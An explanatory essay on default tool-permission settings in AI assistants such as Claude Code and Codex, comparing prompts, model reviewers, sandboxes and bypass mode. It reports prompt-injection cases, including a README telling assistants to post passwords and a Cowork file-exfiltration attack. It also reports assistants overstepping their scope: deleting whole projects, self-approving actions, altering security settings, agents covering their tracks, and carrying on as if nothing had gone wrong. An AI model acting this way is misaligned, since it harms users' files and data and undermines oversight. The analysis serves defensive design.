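# Will AI assistant providers make tool use safe by default?

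## Tool permissions and what counts as an adequate default

An AI assistant combines a language model with tools that let it run commands, edit files, send messages and browse the web for its user. To use a tool, the model makes a tool call, which is a request to do something outside the conversation. The company that makes the assistant (the provider) decides which tool calls run immediately and which wait for permission. Users can usually change these settings, but the provider chooses the default, which applies unless they do. People disagree about whether providers will choose safe defaults, because every request for permission makes the product slower and less attractive.

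### One request, step by step

Suppose a programmer opens an assistant in a project folder and types "clean up the old files in this project". The harness, the program that surrounds the model and carries out its tool calls, passes those words to the model with a list of available tools. The model starts with harmless calls, such as listing the folder and opening a few files. Then it proposes a shell command, a typed instruction to the operating system:

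`find . -mtime +90 -delete`

Suppose a model issues a command to delete every file in a folder that nobody has changed for more than ninety days. Before running the command, the harness checks the settings and decides whether to allow it. If the command runs, the harness returns the result to the model, which picks its next call. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe this loop in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* and note that one session may repeat it hundreds of times.

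By "old" files, the user probably meant leftover temporary files, but the command also deletes a licence text that nobody has needed to change and the only copy of last year's product photographs. It can also delete files in the hidden folder where Git, the tool programmers use to keep earlier versions of their work, stores its history, so the obvious way to recover the files may be lost too. `find` prints nothing when a deletion succeeds, so the model may well get a blank result that looks like success.

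Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding assistants misusing their access to files. In 50 of them, the model worked on the right task but did more than it was asked. For example, one assistant was told to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all of the project's code. Among the reports that recorded how the assistant reacted to the harm, 68% described it carrying on as if nothing had gone wrong. People are more likely to report failures than uneventful use, so these figures describe how assistants fail but not how often. Anthropic, which provides the coding assistant Claude Code, gives a similar example, adapted from its own incident log, in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A user asked the assistant to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of the code, and it issued a command to delete branches on the shared server when the user may have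 meant only local ones.

Prompt injection enters at a different point, through the content a tool call returns. It consists of instructions hidden in content the assistant reads, meant to make it act against its user. One of the old files might be a README from an abandoned package, with a line telling AI assistants to post the project's passwords to some web address. Opening that file looks harmless and usually needs no permission, but the model then reads the line along with the user's request and may follow it. Zhong and colleagues found injection in 21 of their reports, compared with 130 in which the model chose a wrong action on its own. Both lead to out-of-scope actions, which are tool calls that go beyond what the user authorised, and you often can't tell from the call alone which of the two caused it.

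### Four ways to handle a tool call

The harness can show the user a permission prompt for the deletion command, which pauses the assistant until the user approves or refuses that tool call. In Claude Code, a typical prompt shows a short description and the command, with options to approve once, approve all similar commands from now on, or refuse, according to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*. Prompts take time and try users' patience. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and one programmer said heavy prompting defeats the point of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Prompts fail through approval fatigue, in which users pay less attention as they answer more of them. They also fail with attentive users, because a prompt shows a command such as `find . -mtime +90 -delete` but doesn't show its effects,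 including whether it would delete photographs.

With automated review, a second model approves or blocks the call in the user's place. This takes extra computing, and it fails when the second model is wrong about what the user authorised. Anthropic examined the dangerous actions its own reviewer had allowed and found that in most cases the reviewer had correctly identified the danger, but had then treated something the user said earlier as consent to an action the user never named.

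A sandbox limits which files and network addresses the assistant can reach, and these limits are enforced by the computer, not by a model. Sandboxes take work to set up, and legitimate commands fail when they need something outside the limits. Zhong and colleagues list test suites and project builds as examples. A sandbox also doesn't protect anything inside it. In the clean-up, it would leave the photographs exposed because they are in the project folder, the one place it has to leave open.

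Tool calls can also run unchecked. Bypass mode has no prompt and no automated review, so it adds no work up front but doesn't stop the model's mistakes. Zhong and colleagues counted automatic approval among the causes in 80 of their 290 reports.

Most products combine these approaches. An assistant might allow file reads freely, run shell commands in a sandbox, and send everything else to a person or a second model. Arguments about a default are usually about such a combination.

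### Why the default matters

Most people keep default settings, even when invited to review them. In *Protective defaults for social media platforms* (2026), Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, reports a randomised trial in which 8,918 adults and teenagers scrolled through a mock social media feed. Partway through, a pop-up invited them to review their safety settings, which were all on by default. About 75% of the adults opened the settings, and 92% of those who did kept every default. The teenagers behaved almost identically.

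Some of that stickiness surely comes from the set-up, because the mock platform had no messaging or posting and nobody gained anything by switching a protection off. An earlier trial that Ofcom describes in the same paper had more mixed results. When a sensitive-content filter was preselected at sign-up, 42% of adults kept it, compared with 15% who chose it when the unfiltered option was preselected. The default nearly tripled the share of people with the protective setting, but more than half of those who had the filter preselected still opted out. Columbia Business School, summarising a meta-analysis of 58 studies, reports that people choosing between two options pick the preselected one 27% more often on average, with large differences between studies.

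People are probably more likely to change permission settings that interrupt them than most other defaults. Someone who sees a prompt every few seconds has a reason to look for a way to turn it off, which Ofcom's participants lacked. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on shell commands. If that is typical, providers can expect users to gradually abandon cautious defaults but tend to keep permissive ones, which never annoy them into changing the setting.

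### Four tests of adequacy

An adequate default has to do four things.

1. It stops hard-to-reverse actions or gets a person to confirm them. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that ASD's ACSC (Australia's national cyber security centre) wrote with five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, takes this line. The news site TechInformed reports that the agencies want human approval for high-impact or difficult-to-reverse actions, and that their examples include deleting critical records. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could establish what was recoverable, 40% involved permanent loss. How permanent a deletion is depends on its surroundings, though. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back every change until the user accepts it, and on such a system the clean-up command could run without a prompt and do no lasting harm.

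2. It keeps the damage bounded if someone fools the model. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published the main argument for this test as *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. A "confused deputy" is a program with privileges that an outsider tricks into using them on the outsider's behalf. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but language models are "inherently confusable", so designers should reduce the likelihood and impact of injection and give up on a complete cure. An internal exercise that Anthropic recounts in *How we contain Claude across products* makes the same point. A researcher tricked an employee into pasting in a prompt whose routine-looking steps included sending the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The assistant complied in 24 of 25 runs. A reviewing model would have had nothing to object to, since the instruction came from the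 user. Only limits on files and network addresses could have held.

3. It lets the user see the setting and change it. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried out five commercial assistants in May and June 2026. Under a setting labelled "Needs approval", the Claude chatbot sometimes approved an action by itself without telling the user, and they found no way to switch this off short of revoking access to the tool. The control should also belong to the user alone, and Zhong and colleagues list cases in which an assistant altered the security settings of the editor it ran in. Control does cut both ways. One user in their collection turned off delete protection so that the assistant could clear out duplicate files, and it later deleted 90% of the project. A protection that people can relax for one task, and that then comes back by itself, would have served that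 user better than a plain on-off switch.

4. It lets legitimate work get done. An assistant that refuses every tool call can pass the other three tests and is useless. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three permission designs with 113 people from outside the software industry, and for this reason reported the share of overreaching actions blocked together with the share of required actions completed. There is a safety reason for the test as well, since people who can't get their work done under a setting tend to turn it off.

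### Two error rates

A safeguard that stops more harmful actions also tends to block more legitimate ones. Two rates measure this tradeoff. The miss rate is the share of harmful or out-of-scope actions that the safeguard lets through, and the false-block rate is the share of legitimate actions that it stops.

Say the clean-up leads to ten tool calls. Eight are legitimate, such as deleting temporary files and the leftovers of old builds. Two are out of scope: deleting the photographs, and posting the passwords to the address in the README. Some safeguard then sorts them like this:

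| | Ran | Stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 8 legitimate actions | 7 | 1 |
| 2 out-of-scope actions | 1 | 1 |

The miss rate is 1 out of 2, or 50%, and the false-block rate is 1 out of 8, or 12.5%. Eight of the ten decisions were right, but that total hides the high miss rate. Bypass mode would have a miss rate of 100% and a false-block rate of 0%, and refusing everything would reverse the two. Neither rate accounts for severity. Lost photographs and leaked passwords count as one miss each, though the user may be able to take the photographs again and can't undo the leak.

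### Two baselines

Much of the argument about defaults depends on what people compare a miss rate with when they judge whether it is low enough.

One baseline for an adequate default is what users do now. Before making automated review (called auto mode) the default in Claude Code, Anthropic tested whether it was "as safe or safer than an average user clicking through prompts". If users would have approved both out-of-scope calls in the example above, a reviewer that stops one of them is an improvement, and a provider that withholds it leaves people worse off.

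The other baseline is the worst case, meaning what can happen when the safeguard fails. Willison (2026), a programmer whose blog post is also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that automated review is better than asking people to approve things all day. But he notes that it missed 11% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's own test, and says he wants to run assistants that have no access to data or tools that could do harm. He gave his reason in March, when he wrote that AI-based protections against injection are non-deterministic by nature and that he wanted a robust sandbox by default. The government agencies take a similar position. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, summarises their advice as assuming that these systems may behave unexpectedly and putting containment and reversibility ahead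 of efficiency.

Willison and Anthropic mostly agree about the facts here. Anthropic's engineers reason from the worst case when they write about sandboxes. Anthropic concedes that "any probabilistic defense has a non-zero miss rate" and recommends designing for containment first.

Both baselines can mislead. Comparing a default with current behaviour sets a low bar when that behaviour is poor, and the provider's earlier stream of prompts may be part of why it is poor. The worst-case baseline, taken far enough, rules out any assistant that can access valuable files. The better choice seems to depend on the source of the harm. Honest errors occur at some average rate, so a safeguard that lowers that rate helps even if it misses some errors. An attacker, however, can try again. If a safeguard misses 10% of attacks, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts gets through is 1 −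 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Real attempts are rarely independent, and a reviewer that blocks a trick once may block it every time, but an attacker can also keep changing the trick. A low average miss rate is therefore less reassuring against injection than a firm limit on what a successful attack can reach.

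## What the main assistants allow by default

Claude Code and Codex, the coding assistants made by Anthropic and OpenAI, handle the clean-up command very differently by default. Claude Code sends it to a second model, which may block it. Codex runs it because the files are in the project folder, where its sandbox allows changes. If the assistant then tries to post the project's passwords to a web address, Claude Code again relies on the second model, while Codex stops and asks the user because its sandbox has no network access.

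The table gives the defaults for these two products and for some of the same companies' chat, browser and background assistants. Each row has a date because the settings change quickly. Soldani (2026) checked the statements about the product in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* against Anthropic's documentation in August and again on 12 November. Between the two checks, Anthropic added 41 pages to the documentation and removed 29, leaving 203.

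| Product | Runs unasked | Reviewed by a model | Prompts the user | Sandbox | Taking access back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code in a terminal or VS Code (November 2026) | File reads; edits in the project folder | Most shell commands and network requests | First read outside the project folder; after repeated blocks | Separate setting | Change mode at any time |
| Codex, and ChatGPT's desktop app (September 2026) | Edits and routine commands in the project folder | Nothing, unless the user turns review on | Internet use; anything outside the project folder | On, with network off | Change mode at any time |
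| Claude in Chrome, newer side panel (August 2026) | Nothing | Every action | Sensitive data entry; granting authorisations; after repeated blocks | Uses the user's own browser | Site by site, in settings |
| ChatGPT with connected apps (August 2026) | Probably low-risk actions | Not specified | Higher-risk actions | Acts on outside accounts | Disconnect each account |
| ChatGPT agent mode (June to September 2026) | Most actions in its browser | Not specified | Logins | Separate remote browser | Clear the browser's data |
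| OpenAI's dots (September 2026) | Ongoing background work | A separate check before acting | Sensitive actions | Own cloud computer | User picks the apps and sets rules |

### How Claude Code's default changed

Claude Code used to ask before every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, published in March 2026, called that default "purposefully conservative" and announced automated review as an alternative. Auto mode began as a research preview for customers on the Team plan, who had to switch it on. Anthropic still advised them to use it in isolated environments.

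On 7 August, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on its individual and Team plans from 14 August. It cited tests in which auto mode caught more dangerous commands than people did. From that date, anyone on those plans who had never chosen a mode started in auto mode and saw a notice about it. People who had chosen a different mode kept it, though some were asked once whether they wanted to switch.

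Enterprise customers and people who use Claude through Anthropic's API or a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock got the change later. Anthropic said it wanted to give administrators time to review it. According to Anthropic's documentation from late November, auto mode is the default in the terminal and in VS Code on every plan and provider from version 2.1.283 onwards. Soldani's handbook lists Claude Code version 2.1.246 on 26 August and 2.1.322 on 12 November, so these users got the change between those dates.

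On 22 October Anthropic said it would extend the change beyond programmers. From the following week, auto mode would be the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would again get an email before the change reached their organisations.

Some sessions still start with manual approval unless someone picks another mode. These include sessions in organisations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and scripts that run Claude Code unattended. There is usually no one to answer a prompt in an unattended run, so a tool call that needs approval fails unless a rule or another program approves it. Before version 2.1.302, some unattended runs could start in auto mode, so Anthropic has tightened this default while loosening the others.

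Anyone can return to manual approval with a keystroke, and administrators can turn auto mode off for a whole organisation. But since version 2.1.247, the manual-mode prompt for a shell command has included an option to approve the command and switch to auto mode, so users who prefer to approve things by hand see that option at almost every command. Bypass mode is harder to reach, because the keystroke doesn't cycle to it unless the user has already enabled it with a setting or a start-up option.

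### What auto mode does with the clean-up

In auto mode, Claude Code reads files and edits those in the project folder without any check, except in a few protected locations. It asks the user before it first reads something outside the folder. Nearly every other action goes to the reviewing model, which is given a long list of things to block and a shorter list of things to allow.

Running the clean-up command, `find . -mtime +90 -delete`, in the project folder matches an entry on each list. Anthropic's default rules allow "local file operations in your working directory" and block "irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session". The block is presumably meant to take precedence, since it is more specific and the user never said which files to delete. To lift a block, Anthropic requires the user to name the action and the particular thing that makes it dangerous, so "clean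 up the old files" shouldn't be enough. This safeguard still depends on a model interpreting the rules that way each time.

Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. In the clean-up, asking one might have been the best safeguard. If the assistant had asked what "old" meant, it would have learned about the photographs before writing any command, and neither a prompt nor a reviewer would have had to catch the mistake.

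Some actions allowed by default affect other people. Claude can upload changes to any ordinary branch of the repository it is working in, including the main one that colleagues share, as long as the reviewer finds no secrets or other forbidden content in the changes. The blocked list includes uploads that overwrite the shared history, changes to live systems, and granting people access to the code.

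When the reviewer blocks an action, Claude gets the reason and usually looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the permission prompts come back. If the reviewer fails to return a verdict, the action doesn't run.

For many users, this default is stricter than what they had before. In June, 5% of people using Claude Code in a terminal had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had rules that Anthropic considers nearly as broad, such as allowing any Python script. Auto mode suspends these rules while it is on. When the default changed in August, programmers who had been letting every Python script run therefore gained an automated check, while those who had been reading each prompt carefully lost a human one.

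Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands works independently of auto mode, according to Anthropic's documentation. A user who accepts the new default without setting up a sandbox relies mostly on a model's judgment for protection.

### Codex keeps its sandbox and still asks a person

By default, OpenAI's Codex has no network access, and a sandbox enforced by the operating system usually limits it to the current project folder. Codex asks the user for permission when it needs to go beyond these limits. OpenAI's configuration guide describes this combination as the lower-risk setup for automated local work. Users can loosen the limits in small steps, for example by letting Codex write to a second folder.

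Until OpenAI released Auto-review, its version of automated review, in April 2026, users had few options between this default and giving up the protections altogether. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier choice as one between frequent human approval and Full Access, which has no sandbox and no prompts.

It replaces fewer human decisions than the name suggests, because the sandbox lets most actions run without approval from a person or a model. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval under either setting. The other 720 would have interrupted the user under the default. The proportions vary with the work and with how the user has set up the sandbox.

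OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The folder and network limits stay the same. The reviewer sees requests to cross them, along with some calls to connected apps and visits to new websites, but not routine actions inside the sandbox. In the clean-up, deleting the photographs is an action inside the project folder, so by OpenAI's description neither the user nor the reviewer would be asked to approve it, even with Auto-review on.

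Auto-review was still off by default in early September. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, covers Codex and the ChatGPT desktop app and recommends starting with "Ask for approval" for most tasks. In the desktop app, users have to enable Auto-review or Full Access in the settings before it appears in the permissions menu, and then select it there.

Codex's Auto-review stops the assistant's current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews. Claude Code instead responds to repeated refusals by going back to asking for permission. A Codex user can override one recent refusal, but only for that exact action and only once, and Auto-review can still block it.

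By the tests of adequacy set out earlier, Codex's default is better at limiting damage when someone fools the model, but Claude Code's default at least requires a check before a destructive command runs inside the project. Neither product turns on both protections by default.

### Browsers, connected apps and background agents

An assistant in a browser can act through accounts the user is already signed in to. By the end of August, automated review was the default in the newer version of the side panel in Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* says that, whichever mode the user has chosen, Claude must ask before it enters potentially sensitive information, grants an authorisation or changes permission settings, and may not make purchases, create accounts or permanently delete anything.

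These limits provide some of the protection that a sandbox provides for a coding assistant, because they rule out some harms regardless of what the reviewer decides about an individual action. Anthropic doesn't explain in the guide what enforces them. Users can also see which sites they have permanently approved and withdraw permission from each one.

ChatGPT can read and act on outside accounts such as email through connected apps. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, updated around late August, lists four levels:

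- always ask
- allow reading
- allow low-risk actions
- allow everything

OpenAI doesn't label any of these settings the default, but it writes that the low-risk one "applies when no account, workspace, app, or connection policy overrides it", which suggests that most people start there. At that level, ChatGPT approves low-risk actions by itself, and riskier ones may need confirmation or be refused. OpenAI lists sending an email, deleting a file and making a purchase among the actions that may need extra review. The standard account-wide menus don't offer "allow everything", though it may be available for individual apps.

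Lowering an app's permission in ChatGPT, such as by changing it to "always ask", doesn't disconnect the app. To end ChatGPT's access to an email account, a user has to disconnect the account separately and may also need to unlink ChatGPT through the email provider.

In July, some of OpenAI's tools still required users' approval often. TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?* describes a test of a ChatGPT feature that carries out longer jobs across a user's apps and files. The reviewer had given it permission to use any app, but it still required approval before doing anything inside one. macOS then required separate permission before ChatGPT could control Keynote, the presentation program.

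Prompts like these make little sense for an assistant that works while its user is away. OpenAI launched dots, its always-on agents, on 29 September. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and asks for approval before sensitive actions. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) adds that users can write their own rules and that a separate check runs before a dot acts. The cloud computer keeps a dot away from the files on the user's machine, but it doesn't protect the email account or shared documents that the user has connected.

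GitHub has been more cautious about a narrower permission. Its Copilot assistant reviews pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. On 1 September, GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) that every review would include Copilot's opinion on whether the change was ready to approve. Copilot's ability to approve changes itself is off by default, and an administrator has to turn it on. Approving a change commits a whole team, which may be why GitHub leaves this setting to administrators.

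### When the settings didn't match the behaviour

Products may not behave as their documentation describes, so Michael and Roesner tested five assistants between late May and early June 2026: the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots, ChatGPT's agent mode, Codex, and Claude Cowork, which works with files on a user's computer. They opened fresh accounts and granted a few permissions, such as access to a test Gmail account or a local folder. They then gave each assistant tasks that needed those permissions and repeated the tasks under every available setting. Finally, they withdrew the permissions and checked whether the assistants had lost access.

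ChatGPT handled permissions very differently in ordinary chats and in agent mode. In an ordinary chat, it asked for approval before every action covered by a permission, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance. In agent mode, where ChatGPT controls a remote browser, they found no permission settings. There it did things without asking that needed approval in a chat, such as opening Gmail.

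Claude's "Needs approval" setting sometimes let the chatbot approve its own action. Claude created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log showed that it had marked the request as needing no approval. This failure was fairly mild, because a draft harms nobody until someone sends it, but a user had no way of knowing which other actions Claude might treat the same way. The researchers reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

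Cowork users could not easily revoke access to their files. Once a user let Cowork read or delete files in a folder, that session kept the permission permanently. A new session started without it, but reopening the old one from the app's history restored the access, contrary to the warning in Cowork's permission request. The only permanent remedies the researchers could find were using the operating system's own controls or uninstalling the app.

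Some of this has changed in later releases. With the four permission levels, ChatGPT's chat mode no longer has to ask every time. Agent mode has changed less, judging by OpenAI's help pages. In September, OpenAI said it pauses when a site needs a login so that the user can take over the browser. That keeps passwords out of the chat, but it doesn't let the user decide what the agent may do once it is signed in. Codex's automated review was still off by default in September.

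The October change to the Claude apps makes the finding about "Needs approval" partly out of date. The researchers had to discover the automated review in a browser log, but it is now the announced default for new sessions in most of those apps. In its announcement, Anthropic doesn't say whether "Needs approval" now always means that a person decides, or mention Cowork's folder permissions.

### Fewer prompts, and a model to answer them

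By default, these products increasingly ask users to approve only sensitive actions instead of every action. Anthropic has gone furthest, making a separate model the first reviewer of actions for most of its users within about seven months of the preview. OpenAI has built the same kind of reviewer but keeps it optional in Codex, where the sandbox already removes most approval prompts. Its newer products, which act on outside accounts and can't shut off the network, rely more on sorting actions by risk.

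Claude Code, Codex and Claude in Chrome still don't use full bypass unless the user chooses it. The closest to a full-bypass default was ChatGPT's agent mode, which had no permissions to set when Michael and Roesner examined it. Sandboxes haven't spread the way automated review has. Codex had one on by default before Auto-review existed, and when Claude Code moved to auto mode, users still had to choose its sandbox separately.

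## The case that providers will supply adequate safeguards

Most defenders of the new defaults helped build them. Engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic argue that constant permission prompts make users less safe, so a company should build much the same product whether it wants smoothness or safety. Providers also see more of what goes wrong than any single user does. And they have money at stake, because businesses want assistants they can control and because providers run the same assistants on their own systems.

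### Friction harms security

Trębacz and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, put the argument most bluntly, under the heading "Approval friction harms security". Having to approve every simple Python script or routine web request that leaves Codex's sandbox frustrates users and often makes long background jobs impossible. They respond in three ways:

- They switch to Full Access. OpenAI still trains the model to follow its policies, but nothing on the computer enforces them.
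- They write approval rules that are far too broad. Some of OpenAI's own staff let Codex run any command beginning with `python`, which covers almost anything a program can do.
- They approve commands they don't understand, because they lack the expertise, are tired of reviewing, or both.

The team's favourite finding was a configuration file that always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, a command that starts another copy of Codex with its protections off. The file's owner would still have seen prompts for other commands, but the assistant could have started an unrestricted copy of itself without a prompt.

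If prompts push enough people into bypass mode, a reviewing model can improve safety overall even if it is worse than a careful person. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode. Suppose that everyone else read their prompts carefully and missed only 10% of dangerous actions. The overall miss rate would be

0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 10% = 32.5%

When Anthropic introduced auto mode, its reviewer missed 17% of a small set of real out-of-scope actions. If everyone used that reviewer, the overall miss rate would be 17%. If some people kept bypassing it, the rate would still be lower than with permission prompts, as long as bypassed sessions made up less than about 19% of the total. This comparison assumes that people answering prompts miss 10% of dangerous actions, which is generous to them, judging by Anthropic's own study of those answers. Its weak point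 is the assumption that dangerous actions are equally common in sessions with and without bypass mode, since people may use bypass mode mainly in throwaway environments where there is little to damage.

Auto mode has a clear commercial benefit. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Anthropic also says that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, though some of that gap may exist because heavier users adopted it first.

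Anthropic noticed approval fatigue within weeks of launching Claude Code and added a sandbox that made the tool both safer and more convenient. The sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% and put a firm limit on what a bad command could reach. But it is still optional, and Anthropic describes it as high-maintenance. Whether a safeguard becomes the default seems to depend on whether it is less trouble than the prompts it replaces, not just on how well it protects people.

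### After the prompts are gone

Once a provider has removed the prompts, most of the remaining friction comes from the safeguard itself. Anthropic's reviewer uses a fast filter to check each action and a slower check to re-examine whatever the filter flags. In Anthropic's tests, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of legitimate actions and missed 6.6% of out-of-scope ones. Adding the slower check cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%, a tradeoff Anthropic accepted.

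That may well have been the right choice, because a reviewer that wrongly stopped one legitimate action in twelve would probably drive many people back to bypass mode. But a provider could use the same friction argument to justify cutting false blocks to 0.2%, then to 0.1%, with more misses each time. To know where to stop, it would need to know how many users give up on the safeguard at each level of strictness, and outsiders can't easily check that.

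The argument is also weaker for careful users. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it said the mode was meant for people who would otherwise bypass permissions, and for tasks where the small gain in safety from approving everything by hand wasn't worth the effort. It called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action. The August change treated both groups alike, because Anthropic justified it by comparison with an average user. Careful users can switch back, but they first have to realise that they are more careful than average.

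### What providers learn from everyone's accidents

A provider can look for patterns across many users and change the product for all of them, while a user who loses a folder learns about only one bad command. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the assistant tried to delete the job with the closest matching name on a shared computing cluster, though it could have been a colleague's. Anthropic tuned its reviewer to catch overreach and honest mistakes like this partly because it had real examples.

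Security flaws make the strongest case for fixes by providers, because most users could never find them. Anthropic received reports of several flaws in Claude Code between mid-2025 and January 2026. Three of them let code run before the user had agreed to anything. Claude Code read a project's settings file as it started, before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so an attacker could put a command in that file and wait for someone to download and open the project. Reading every prompt carefully wouldn't have protected the user. Anthropic fixed the problem by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before processing the file.

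Another attack got files out of Claude Cowork without breaking its sandbox. The attacker hid instructions and a key to their own Anthropic account in a file. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's other files to that account. The sandbox allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's own address, which Cowork needs to work. Anthropic now rejects requests that use any key except the one issued for that session.

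CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, makes a similar argument about platforms in general, saying that platform-level security can provide "universal guardrails" that individual developers can't. Its example is app stores removing malicious apps. CCIA has an interest in this conclusion because its members include companies that run large platforms, but the Claude Code and Cowork fixes fit the description.

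Providers don't see everything, though. Outsiders reported the flaws in both Claude Code and Cowork, so Anthropic partly depended on other people to look for problems and report them. Some attacks also leave little evidence. Anthropic notes that once hidden instructions have tricked an assistant into sending data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. For its August announcement, Anthropic studied harmful sessions only from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data.

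Providers also lack local knowledge. By default, Anthropic's reviewer treats only the code repository the user is working in as trusted. It can't identify the employer's cloud storage unless someone specifies it.

Even when a provider understands a problem, it may not have a good fix. Anthropic tried rewriting the instructions for auto mode's reviewer to stop it mistaking earlier remarks for consent, but every change it tried did more harm than good. Outside testing has helped more. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information about its surroundings. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the improved reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

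These lessons don't automatically protect people who use other companies' assistants. Anthropic expects those companies to run into the same failures, and calls for shared benchmarks and norms for disclosing such failures.

### What business customers want

Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, adopted Claude Code in late 2025. Its engineers hated approving permission prompts, but the company didn't let them skip permissions because it considered the security and legal risks too great. Kai Zhou, an engineer there, started building a system in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person on Slack. He shelved it when Anthropic released auto mode. Vorwerck tells the story to promote Anthropic's product, but a customer spending engineering time on building a missing safeguard is still decent evidence of demand.

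It is harder to show that safeguards win contracts. Vorwerck profiles Nuro, the business software company Gusto and the healthcare technology company Garner Health, and all three were using Claude Code before auto mode came out. Auto mode changed how they used it. Zhou once started an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. Longer runs can bring in more revenue, so a provider has a reason to supply safeguards even when no contract depends on them. But this is a reason to build whatever satisfies a customer's security department, which may not protect a person at home.

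Security departments don't always get what they want. Some asked Anthropic why their software couldn't monitor activity inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine, a simulated computer that isolates the assistant's work. The isolation that contains Claude also blocks the monitoring software. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve activity logs afterwards, but admits this isn't the same as live monitoring.

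Microsoft markets agent controls as a business product. In Technology Record's *Issue 40* (2026), Microsoft vice-president Alym Rayani describes Agent 365 as a central place for a company to register its agents and control their access. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* also lists tool permissions and monitoring of agents' actions among the controls it increasingly focuses on. Providers evidently expect demand for agent security. But if they can sell it separately, they have some reason to leave the best controls out of the basic product.

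Some protections that businesses want reach everyone else. The core of Anthropic's reviewer is the same for all users, and customers add their own policies to it. But many of the extra protections cover only the companies that set them up. Nuro's engineers block the most dangerous commands, including recursive deletes, which remove a folder and everything in it. Gusto routes its assistants' connections to outside tools through a system that inspects them. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at Garner Health, has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. He told Vorwerck that letting everyone build their own workflows without monitoring "would be very dangerous". Someone with a personal subscription gets the reviewer but has to set up any other protections themselves.

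Claude Cowork is the best counterexample, because its users get stronger isolation than programmers do. Anthropic didn't expect office workers to judge shell commands, so it ran Cowork's code in a virtual machine that could access only the folders the user chose. It later moved the part that directs the assistant outside the virtual machine, because start-up failures made the product unusable, but the code Claude writes still runs inside. So providers can build stronger protection for less expert users, at least when they design a product for those users from the start.

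### The cost of a public failure

A serious accident can also damage a provider's reputation, and providers can expect rivals to keep bringing it up. According to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July and at times tried to cover their tracks. Two months later, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, publicly called it a "warning shot".

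Reputation probably gives providers less reason to prevent small accidents. If an assistant deletes someone's photographs, the loss may never become public, and the user may feel at fault for approving the command. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto who uses auto mode, told Vorwerck that "you're still responsible for what happens". When customers think that way, an accident does less damage to the provider's reputation.

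### Running the same settings in-house

Anthropic has a strong reason to want a good reviewer for auto mode. Its staff use auto mode by default, so the company suffers directly when the reviewer fails, and it could lose its own training runs. Anthropic describes a long session in which Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 parts of a computing cluster. Claude had also queued deletions that would have shut down AI training jobs on hundreds of chips. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. In another case, Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode blocked the attempt.

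OpenAI's staff also rely on automated review. By April, Auto-review accounted for most of the tokens (the units of text that models process) they used in Codex's desktop app.

But OpenAI uses other protections alongside the reviewer. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that administrators require staff to keep the sandbox on, so staff can't switch to Full Access. Codex can reach approved web addresses freely, but it can't reach blocked sites and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. If security software detects something unusual, an AI system checks Codex's logs to work out what the user wanted and passes its analysis to the security team. Ordinary Codex users start with a stricter network setting, but they can switch to Full Access, and they probably have no security team to notice if something goes wrong.

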